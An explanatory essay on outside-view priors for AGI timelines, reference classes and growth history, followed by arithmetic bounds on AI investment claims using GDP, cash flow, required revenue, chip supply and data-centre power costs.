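One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer from the research group Epoch AI, objected that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" and called the method useless. The objection is fair if the trials are meant literally. But choosing f = 1/300 amounts to judging that, as of 1956, AGI had a 25 percent chance of arriving within a century, and a person can hold or dispute that opinion without believing in trials.

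The start date matters less, provided f is small. With f = 1/100, Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, is 8.9 percent for a 1956 start and 12 percent for a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, cuts the chance to 0.22 percent if every year counts equally. When Davidson instead weights each year by its technical progress, which was far slower in ancient times, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 trials and the chance rises to 5 percent.

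### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. In another version of the model, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years that the field has accumulated. Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by 11 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent for US research as a whole. At the faster rate, about two and a half times as many trials fit into a year. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40:

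40 / (159 + 40 + 299) ≈ 8 percent

That is about double the 4 percent from calendar years.

Another version defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far. By Davidson's estimate, that computing power had grown by nearly 18 factors of ten since 1956, 11 from cheaper computing and the rest from higher spending. For 2036 he assumed two more factors of ten from cheaper computing, and a largest training run costing either $100 million or $100 billion. At the higher figure, computing power would grow in 16 years by more than a third as many factors of ten as it had in the previous 64. The two spending assumptions give a 7 and a 13 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Davidson then gave half the weight to versions that start counting trials much later, which leaves out most of the failed ones, and reached 15 percent.

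The table shows what Davidson believed in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials are calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Trials are increases in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Trials are increases in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined central estimate starts with 30 percent weight on each version and 10 percent on AGI being impossible. The weights then shift away from versions that gave AGI a higher probability of arriving before 2020. For example, a forecaster who started with equal weight on f = 1/10 and f = 1/100 would have 17 percent on f = 1/10 by 2020. The combined central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is 20 percent, with a range from 5 to 35 percent.

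Davidson also adjusted the estimate for readers who were sure in 2021 that AGI was at least five years away. Counting the years through 2025 as failures lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Those years have passed without AGI, so 4.6 percent is now the more relevant figure, although it still depends on the 2021 assumptions about spending.

### When reference classes disagree by a factor of billions

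In 2023, Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collected reference classes for what superhuman AGI might do once it exists. Its estimates of the share of other species' resources that a newly dominant intelligent species captures range from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.5, a factor of more than six billion.

The entries differ so much because they measure different things, and more data would not make them agree. They include the share of land that humans use or modify, the share of animal biomass made up of humans and their livestock, and versions adjusted for how exceptional humans are among species. Any single base rate taken from them depends on which entries are used and how they are combined. The weighted arithmetic mean is 6 percent, while the weighted geometric mean is 0.014 percent.

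Base-rate estimates sometimes depend almost entirely on the starting assumption. No invention has ever caused human extinction, yet Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that a threatening invention would do so range from 0.6 to 6.3 percent. These estimates depend on which inventions count as threatening and on a prior that adds half an imagined extinction and half an imagined survival to the record.

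Freitas-Groff defends the exercise because it shows what people rely on. A high estimate of the danger, for instance, relies on what humans did to other animals. Knowing this is useful in an argument, but it falls far short of measuring a risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts such cases with car accidents, where switching datasets might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent. The first arrival of AGI is an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* says that statistical tools cannot solve the reference class problem for individual cases, though they can reduce it when someone makes many predictions at once.

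### Two readings of economic history

Forecasters also base a prior on how often economic growth has sped up in the past, because output should eventually grow much faster if AI could soon do most human work.

Income per person in the United States has risen steadily for about 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart 2026) puts Britain's growth in the strongest years of the Industrial Revolution at 2.3 percent a year, compared with an average of 2.2 percent in the United States from 2000 to 2025. Given this record, a forecast of 20 percent growth should start with a very low probability.

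The longer record looks different. Income per person in Britain grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913, a roughly fifteenfold acceleration. Data in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggest that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the world economy. A simple formula describes this pattern:

growth rate = g × (size of the economy relative to today)^B

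Here g is today's growth rate. If B is 0, the growth rate stays constant. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. For any B above 0, the formula gives infinite output after 1/(B × g) years. Starting from 3 percent growth, that takes 33 years if B is 1 and 61 years if B is 0.55.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel tested the case B = 1 and rejected it. David Roodman, who had built a growth model of this type, replied that the important question is whether B is above 0, and estimated it at about 0.55 for the world economy since 10,000 BC. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his estimate depends on guesses about output thousands of years ago. Holden Karnofsky, who uses accelerating growth to argue that this century is unusually important, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in *A note on historical economic growth*.

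Extrapolating the acceleration has already failed once. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report, describes how Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population in 1960 and projected that it would become infinite in 2026. They were joking about the date, but the curve did fit the past, when more people produced more ideas, which raised output and fed still more people. It stopped fitting because people in richer societies began to have fewer children. Those who expect explosive growth reply that AI could restart this feedback loop, because a company can turn output directly into more AI workers.

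Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, offers another argument against the comparison by measuring the historical acceleration against normal year-to-year variation in growth. Ten times the medieval average is only 0.7 percent a year, and single years with growth that fast were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began. Growth at ten times the modern average is much rarer. By that measure, an acceleration of the same size today would bring growth in the richest economies to about 2.8 percent a year.

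This weakens the claim that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth as incredible as 20 percent growth sounds now. But the precedent is still somewhat relevant, since one good year is very different from faster growth that lasts for generations.

Recent growth figures do not settle the matter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. Part of that growth came from building and equipping data centres, which would raise output for a while even if the AI inside them disappointed.

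Growth history is also a better check on claims about the economy than on claims about capability. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that standard theory permits such growth only if several conditions hold together, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued spending on the things that AI automates. They suggest starting with the level of output. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, and one that grows tenfold grows by 16.6 percent. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. If they are right, AGI could arrive early and growth could still look fairly ordinary for years.

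*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will occur by the end of the century. It defines explosive growth as growth roughly ten times faster than is typical in today's richest economies, and cautions that any such forecast applies economic models outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### What these priors can screen

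Davidson's 4.6 percent probability of AGI by 2036 is odds of about 1 to 21. Moving from there to 99 percent requires evidence about 2,000 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Few people who announce a date with certainty have tried to present such evidence. Moving from 4.6 percent down to 0.1 percent also requires evidence, about 48 times as likely if AGI isn't coming by 2036 as if it is. The long history of failure to build AGI doesn't count as new evidence, because the prior already includes those years.

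The priors are much less useful against a moderate claim. To move from the prior to a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036, someone needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 21. Recent progress in AI could plausibly provide that, but it is hard to be sure because impressive systems would also appear in a world where AGI takes until 2060. The dispute is then about how to interpret that progress, and the prior doesn't help resolve it.

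Strong evidence also makes the choice of prior less important. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises Davidson's low and high estimates from 1 and 18 percent to 5 and 52 percent, which are still far apart. A ratio of 1,000 raises both above 90 percent. Davidson gives the example of the next iPhone's release date, for which a prior is useless once Apple has announced the date.

One weakness of the framework that Davidson lists is that it excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. As systems improve, the same omission can make the estimates too low.

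### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Some of the model's inputs are out of date. Davidson's cautious assumption was that spending on the largest training runs would reach $100 million by 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, already puts it at $100 million to $1 billion. In the version of the model that counts computing power, faster spending means that more trials have already failed, which lowers the chance of success per trial, but more trials may also fit into the coming decade.

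Davidson's later work focuses more on what drives AI progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents the 2021 priors alongside a model Davidson published in 2023, which estimates how much computing power AI would need and how quickly research spending will grow. The model's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, is 2043. The 2021 priors gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100. Transformative AI and AGI are not identical targets, but the contrast shows how much a forecaster's answer can change after adding the evidence that the priors excluded. In 2026 Davidson published an article arguing that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but would not prevent one (listed in Forethought's *Tom Davidson*).

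Forecasts based on direct evidence now change far faster than any prior of this kind. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By contrast, one more year without AGI changes the annual chance in Davidson's calendar-year version from 1 in 370 to 1 in 371.

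Expert opinion can change just as quickly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and called them "alien tools" two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Some forecasters who rely mainly on direct evidence still give the outside view a little weight. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander leaves some probability on dates after 2045, partly to account for the outside view and partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

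## Bounds from national income, cash flow and required revenue

Claims about money have firmer limits than claims about dates. Statisticians measure what a country produces, companies report how much cash they take in, and customers have budgets. An analyst can compare a claimed sum with each of these, but the comparison works only if both figures measure the same thing, and for AI spending they often don't.

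### What a headline sum counts

The most quoted figure for AI investment in 2026 is the capex of the US hyperscalers, which stock analysts expect to reach $794 billion. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) points out that this figure leaves out private companies and foreign ones, includes assets unrelated to AI, and counts some spending on data centres outside the United States.

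The bank's economists added the missing companies and subtracted what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all growth since then went to AI. Where possible, they also excluded finance leases, which can put the same server in two companies' accounts. They estimate that AI investment in 2026 is about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. By that estimate, the $794 billion is about $200 billion too low for the world and $200 billion too high for the US.

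Two cross-checks gave similar totals. One compared the profits of companies that supply the build-out with what analysts had projected in 2022, and the other used official investment statistics and trade data. Customs records are largely independent of hyperscalers' spending plans, so the agreement is some evidence for the totals. But the main estimate and the profit check both attribute growth since 2022 to AI, and any error in that assumption would affect both. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put the AI share of hyperscaler capex at roughly 75 percent, which is close to the result of subtracting the 2022 level.

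Some totals cover fewer companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the guidance of four companies and gets $720–740 billion for 2026.

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $720–740 billion | 2026 | All capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
| $794 billion | 2026 | All capex of US hyperscalers, wherever they build |
| $581 billion | 2026 | AI investment located in the US |
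| $1 trillion | 2026 | AI investment worldwide |
| $1.8 trillion | Since 2022, to the end of 2026 | AI investment worldwide |
| Over $3 trillion | Up to 30 years from October 2026 | Future payments promised by five companies, some unrelated to AI |

Investment spending also differs from its contribution to growth. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, so a server assembled in Mexico adds nothing to US GDP when an American company buys it. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to information-processing equipment and software. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) subtracts technology imports, which lowers the contribution of technology investment to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The adjusted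 contribution averaged around 20 percent of GDP growth over the first nine months of the year, which is still large for a category that makes up about 4 percent of the economy.

The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimates that data centres and chip factories have added 0.4 percentage points a year to US growth since 2022. According to a footnote, this may be too high because companies import some of the equipment.

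### More than $3 trillion in commitments

By the end of October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) splits Bloomberg's total into $1.3 trillion for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Some leases run for 30 years. The other orders include content for Alphabet and Amazon, and hardware for Meta that is unrelated to data centres.

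The annual cost of a commitment depends heavily on how many years the payments are spread over. Meta has promised to pay more than $800 billion, a little under half of it for data-centre leases that have not started. If those leases cost $400 billion in equal annual payments, Meta would pay about $13 billion a year if they all ran for 30 years, or $40 billion a year if they all ran for ten. Both amounts are far below the $135–145 billion that Meta expects to spend on capex in 2026.

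Adding the commitments to capex forecasts counts some of the money twice. Chips that a company orders in 2026 for delivery in 2027 are included in both its current commitments and its forecast capex.

At least two other totals are also reported as "$3 trillion". Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a Morgan Stanley estimate of seven companies' off-balance-sheet commitments. The seven include the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, so the total may count both a hyperscaler's order for Nvidia chips and Nvidia's order for the memory inside them. Bloomberg's *AI’s $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (2026) uses the figure for the cost of building the data centres that the AI boom needs, whoever pays.

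Axios cautions that the timing of the payments is unclear and that companies could renegotiate them. So far, leases that have not yet begun have grown from $662 billion at the end of 2025, according to a Moody's report covered by Fortune (2026), to $1.09 trillion by August, according to Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026).

### Spending as a share of GDP

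To apply this bound, the analyst divides a year's spending by a year's GDP for the same territory and compares the result with a ceiling. US AI investment of $581 billion is 1.8 percent of US GDP of about $32 trillion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports 2.4 percent for the same year because it divides five companies' worldwide capex of $755 billion by US GDP alone. The paper acknowledges that this makes the ratio approximate.

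One possible ceiling is total US private investment, which is what businesses and households spend on buildings, machines, software and homes. Wachter and Wachter put this at about $5.5 trillion for 2026, and the five companies' capex would be 14 percent of it. That capex nearly doubled from 2025 to 2026. If it kept doubling every year, it would reach $6 trillion in 2029, more than all US private investment today. Doubling can't go on that long unless much of the building happens abroad or total investment rises enormously.

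Past investment booms suggest a lower ceiling. Goldman Sachs puts the peak of earlier technology build-outs at 2 to 5 percent of GDP and forecasts 2.8 percent for US AI investment in 2028. But this range is not a hard limit, and Aldasoro and colleagues cite booms in Japanese commercial property and Australian mining that were more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as AI investment was in mid-2025.

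Whether a spending forecast looks plausible can depend on whether it is compared with US or world GDP. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Three trillion dollars would be about 9 percent of today's US GDP, well above the range for earlier technologies, but only 2.7 percent of world GDP, which is about $111 trillion. The comparison with world GDP is fairer because the claim concerns the whole industry, although American companies would probably have to raise most of the money.

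### Spending against operating cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash that a business brings in from customers after paying its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the shortfall.

Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow by about 23 percent. The ratio of capex to cash flow therefore rose by a factor of 1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38 each year. With capex C and cash flow F, the two become equal after

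t = ln(F / C) / ln(1.38) years.

If capex is 85 percent of cash flow, t, the time until the two are equal, is half a year. Epoch AI estimated that capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moved that estimate to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for the seasons delayed it by about a quarter.

The forecast held up. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion in cash flow. Capex had never before exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. 李 (2026) reports in *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低* that both had grown faster than the trend, cash flow by 29 percent and capex by about 100 percent.

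The dates for single companies were less accurate. On trend, Alphabet would have crossed around the first quarter of 2027 and Meta around the third quarter of that year. Alphabet's free cash flow was already negative in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta's was negative in the third. One-off payments can easily make free cash flow negative in a single quarter. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 came partly from a $5.2 billion European Union fine, according to 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

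Spending continued after free cash flow turned negative. The five companies cut share buybacks by 83 percent, Alphabet raised about $41 billion from new shares and debt, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). The companies also remained profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its life. Negative free cash flow marked the point at which the boom began to depend on savings, lenders and shareholders, so treating it as the end of the boom would have been a false alarm.

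The same arithmetic shows how much they would have to supply. At an annual rate, capex is about $743 billion and cash flow $724 billion. If capex grew by 70 percent and cash flow by 23 percent for another year, they would reach $1,262 billion and $890 billion, leaving a gap of about $370 billion before any dividends. For comparison, Aldasoro and colleagues put all outstanding loans from private credit funds to AI companies at just over $200 billion. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies' free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Epoch AI's measure leaves out most of the cost of new finance leases, so the companies are taking on more obligations than the cash gap includes.

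### The revenue needed to repay the investment

Lenders and shareholders will fill that gap only if they expect revenue from customers to repay it. The revenue required depends on the size of the investment (K), the life of the equipment in years (L), the annual return that investors require (r) and the margin (m), which is the share of revenue left after running costs but before the cost of the equipment.

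revenue per year = K × [r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))] / m

The part in square brackets is the formula for a mortgage payment. It gives the equal yearly sum that repays one dollar, with interest, over L years.

If the $1 trillion of worldwide AI investment in 2026 has a five-year life and must return 15 percent a year, the bracket comes to 0.298 and the owners need $298 billion a year in cash. At a 60 percent margin, that requires revenue of about $497 billion a year for five years. Wachter and Wachter assume the 15 percent return for AI capital, while the life and margin are round numbers for illustration. The table varies each assumption in turn.

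| Life | Return | Margin | Revenue needed per year, per $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15% | 60% | $497 billion |
| 4 years | 15% | 60% | $584 billion |
| 10 years | 15% | 60% | $332 billion |
| 5 years | 8% | 60% | $417 billion |
| 5 years | 15% | 40% | $746 billion |

The required revenue grows with each further year of capex. If the industry invested $1 trillion a year for five years, it would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once and would need about $2.5 trillion in annual revenue. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* reports a similar figure from the consultancy Bain, $2 trillion a year by 2030.

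On the same assumptions, the $1.8 trillion invested since 2022 would need about $900 billion a year in revenue, but *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. This comparison overstates the gap, because some of the equipment is not running yet and Meta earns its return by selling more advertising, which nobody books as AI revenue. The market was also growing several-fold a year. The gap still rules out the claim that the investment has already paid for itself.

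Carpinelli and colleagues are much more optimistic. Starting from the rental price of computing, they infer that a fully used data centre repays its cost in around one year. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building and cooling. In October 2025 cloud companies listed such racks for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, against running costs of about $0.2 million.

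By the formula above, the owner needs about $1.5 million a year per rack, including running costs, to earn 15 percent over five years. The lowest list price could fall by three-quarters and still cover that. This estimate leaves out staff, software, idle time and the discounts in long contracts, but those would have to be very large to reduce the return to 15 percent at the current list price.

Both results can be true because they concern different payments. A cloud company can recover its costs quickly by renting racks to an AI company that pays with its investors' money. The build-out as a whole pays off only when end customers spend enough. Adding the cloud company's revenue to the AI company's would count the same dollars twice.

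### Working from users, or from the investment itself

The asset manager PIMCO estimated potential revenue from the number of users that $200 billion of servers could support. At $350,000 each, that is about 570,000 servers. PIMCO assumed that each one produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second and is busy half the time. At typical consumer usage, they could serve 4.9 billion people, with a range of 2 to 8 billion. If each person paid $20 a month, the industry would take in about $1.2 trillion a year, or 4 percent of US GDP.

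The $1.2 trillion is what full capacity would earn in a year at $20 a month per user. Repayment takes much less, so the figure does not prove excess. By the formula above, $200 billion of servers needs about $99 billion a year, or about $20 a year from each of 4.9 billion users. PIMCO was testing how much value investors were counting on, and it does not claim that the servers need $1.2 trillion a year to break even. It also allows that software agents may use much of the capacity, in which case the world's population would not limit demand.

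Wachter and Wachter run the calculation backwards. They assume that the companies expect to break even and ask how much more productive AI must have become to justify the spending. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it. When productivity rises by a factor x, companies want x times as much equipment. In the model they buy it all in the first year and replace what wears out in the next three:

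investment over four years = 620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 3 × 0.25x)

Actual and expected investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives x ≈ 2.7. A single forecast, for 2027, accounts for $1,090 billion of that total. Stopping at 2026 gives x ≈ 2.0.

Wachter and Wachter say that this shows what managers believe, and that the managers could be wrong. The spending might be a bubble, or each company might be building for a market that only one of them can win. So the result isn't evidence that the investment will pay off. It is more useful to a sceptic, because it shows which number to dispute. Anyone who thinks AI has become only 50 percent more productive must accept that much of the investment will lose money.

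### Altman's $7 trillion

In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was seeking money to expand the world's chip production, a venture that might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were about $527 billion, so the upper figure equalled about 13 years of sales. If the factories lasted ten years and the return and margin were the same as before, a $7 trillion investment would have needed about $2.3 trillion in annual revenue, more than four times 2023 sales of all chips, including those for cars and phones.

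The plan failed the check, and nobody has raised such a fund. The following month, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had never said he was raising $7 trillion.

But the sum itself soon looked less strange. In 2025 the consultancy McKinsey published an article on "a $7 trillion race to scale data centers", which Aldasoro and colleagues use for their projections. Goldman Sachs's forecasts imply nearly $5 trillion of AI investment worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2028, even if the world economy does not grow. Chip sales were a reasonable yardstick for a single chipmaking venture, but an analyst who used them in 2024 to dismiss $7 trillion as a total for the whole industry, including buildings and power equipment, might well have been wrong.

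### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. That is about 13 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, so the company could not pay from what it was then earning. Critics got a ratio of more than 100 to 1 because they divided eight years of payments by one year of revenue.

A more useful calculation is how fast revenue would have to grow to cover the bill. If all of its revenue went to computing, OpenAI would need to grow by 59 percent a year for eight years, reaching annual revenue of about $530 billion. If only half went to computing, OpenAI would need to grow by 76 percent a year, reaching about $1.2 trillion. Money from investors would lower both rates. The promise therefore depended on exceptional growth or a great deal of outside funding, but we can't tell from this calculation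 whether OpenAI would get either.

Revenue has so far exceeded the 59 percent path, which required about $21 billion for the whole of 2026. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Its run rate rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August, according to You and Bye.

The commitments have also changed. OpenAI's February 2026 target of $600 billion covered spending only to 2030, so it may not be a retreat from $1.4 trillion. Paying it from revenue alone would take revenue growth of 86 percent a year, because there are fewer years to earn the money, and the July figure was higher still. Most of the payments are still to come, so it is too early to call the original claim true or false.

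### Six years to the size of the world economy

You and Bye apply a bound to the revenue trend itself. OpenAI and Anthropic together had a run rate of about $105 billion in August 2026, and their combined revenue had at least tripled in each of the two previous years. If it keeps tripling, the number of years until it matches world GDP of $111 trillion is

ln(111,000 / 105) / ln(3) ≈ 6.3.

Starting from the $200 billion estimate for the whole generative AI market gives 5.8 years. You and Bye call the result very naive and do not offer it as a forecast.

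| August of | Combined run rate if it triples yearly | Share of today's world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $105 billion | 0.1% |
| 2027 | $315 billion | 0.3% |
| 2028 | $945 billion | 0.9% |
| 2029 | $2.8 trillion | 2.6% |
| 2030 | $8.5 trillion | 8% |
| 2031 | $26 trillion | 23% |
| 2032 | $77 trillion | 69% |
| 2033 | $230 trillion | 207% |

The inputs are rough, but the result is not very sensitive to them. The two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently, and revenue includes sales from one business to another, which GDP leaves out. Doubling the ceiling to allow for this adds less than eight months, and even a ceiling ten times as high would add only about two years. The tripling must therefore stop within about a decade, unless AI makes the economy grow at an unprecedented rate.

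The bound gives almost no information about 2027. Another tripling would bring revenue to 0.3 percent of the world economy, and the size of the world economy doesn't prevent that. A forecaster who knows only that the tripling must end within six years, and who thinks each year is equally likely to be the first without it, should still give another tripling next year a probability of five in six. Justifying a lower probability takes more specific evidence, such as how fast other companies of this size have grown or how these companies' own growth is changing. You and Bye see a possible slowdown. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though they warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take these rates literally.

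## Bounds from chips, electricity and training arithmetic

Every processor in an AI data centre has a price and a power rating, so a claim about dollars implies a number of processors and an amount of electricity. A reader can check any one of the three against limits on the others. Claims about electricity usually use gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. For scale, Epoch AI puts New York State's peak demand at about 31 GW.

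### What one gigawatt costs

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, publish the assumptions behind a Goldman Sachs model of the AI build-out. They use Nvidia's Rubin generation of processors:

- Each processor costs $80,500, including its share of the server.
- Each processor draws 3,000 watts.
- The whole facility draws 1.2 watts for every watt of computing equipment, mostly because of cooling.
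- The building costs $15 million per megawatt.
- New power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt.

One gigawatt then supports

1,000,000,000 / (3,000 × 1.2) ≈ 278,000 processors.

The processors cost $22.4 billion, the building $15 billion and the power supply $2.5 billion, for a total of about $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $500 billion buys roughly 12 GW. The table changes one assumption at a time.

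| Assumption changed | Cost of 1 GW | Capacity for $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $39.9 billion | 12.5 GW |
| Building costs $10 million per megawatt | $34.9 billion | 14.3 GW |
| Building costs $20 million per megawatt | $44.9 billion | 11.1 GW |
| Processors cost 25% less | $34.3 billion | 14.6 GW |
| Power supply already exists | $37.4 billion | 13.4 GW |
| Overhead factor is 2.5 | $28.2 billion | 17.7 GW |

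The overhead of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI, which applies it to a chip's own rated power to account for servers, networking and cooling. Goldman's 1.2 covers only what the building adds. If the 3,000 watts already include each processor's share of the server, using 2.5 counts that power twice. The last row shows why cost per gigawatt is a poor measure of value. A wasteful facility costs less per gigawatt because each gigawatt supports fewer processors, but its cost per processor rises from about $144,000 to $212,000.

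Actual projects give similar prices. Epoch AI puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at about 1.1 GW and $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a projection that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, will exceed 9 GW by 2029. If the whole sum goes into that capacity, the price is at most $56 billion per gigawatt. At these prices, $500 billion buys roughly 9 to 16 GW. A company that promised 50 GW for the same money would have $10 billion per gigawatt, less than the building alone costs in Goldman's model.

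OpenAI rents most of its computing, so converting its yearly spending into capacity requires a different calculation. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dividing that spending by the midpoint capacity of 1.25 GW gives about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, which at that rate would pay for an average of about 3.9 GW. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, which implies an average of about 3.7 GW. The spending claim is therefore consistent with the capacity forecasts.

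Converting dollars to gigawatts is less reliable for sums spent over many years, because some of the money goes to replacing processors. Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is $7.6 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2031, which would buy 190 GW at $40 billion per gigawatt. All of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Processors last about four to six years, while buildings last about 20. If processors last five years, the owner of one gigawatt must spend another $22.4 billion every five years without adding any capacity. The 190 GW is therefore an upper limit on the capacity that the $7.6 trillion would add.

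### Would there be enough chips?

US utilities and grid operators have steeply raised their forecasts of how much electricity data centres will need. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) tests whether the world could make enough chips to fill the data centres in those forecasts. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental advocacy group, commissioned the study. Utilities use the demand forecasts to justify new gas plants and pipelines.

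The test has four steps:

1. Add up the forecasts. London Economics found figures covering 77 percent of the US power market and took the lowest where a forecaster gave a range. Data-centre demand rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030. Growth from 2025 to 2030 was 57 GW.
2. Estimate the power that each new AI chip brings with it, including cooling, storage and networking. The estimate starts at just over 1,500 watts in 2025 and rises by about 3 percent a year, to just over 1,750 watts in 2030.
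3. Divide the growth in demand by the power per chip. The forecasts require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
4. Project the world's supply. Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 3.85 million data-centre chips in 2023. London Economics assumed growth of 19 percent in 2024, 11 percent in 2025, 10 percent a year through 2028 and 7.6 percent after that, an average of 10.7 percent. Annual output reaches 7.9 million in 2030.

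On these assumptions, the chips made from 2025 to 2030 could support 63 GW of new demand worldwide. Meeting the US forecasts would take 57 GW of that, or 90 percent, and those forecasts leave out a quarter of the US market. The United States was buying slightly less than half of the world's chips, so London Economics concluded that developers could not build everything in the forecasts.

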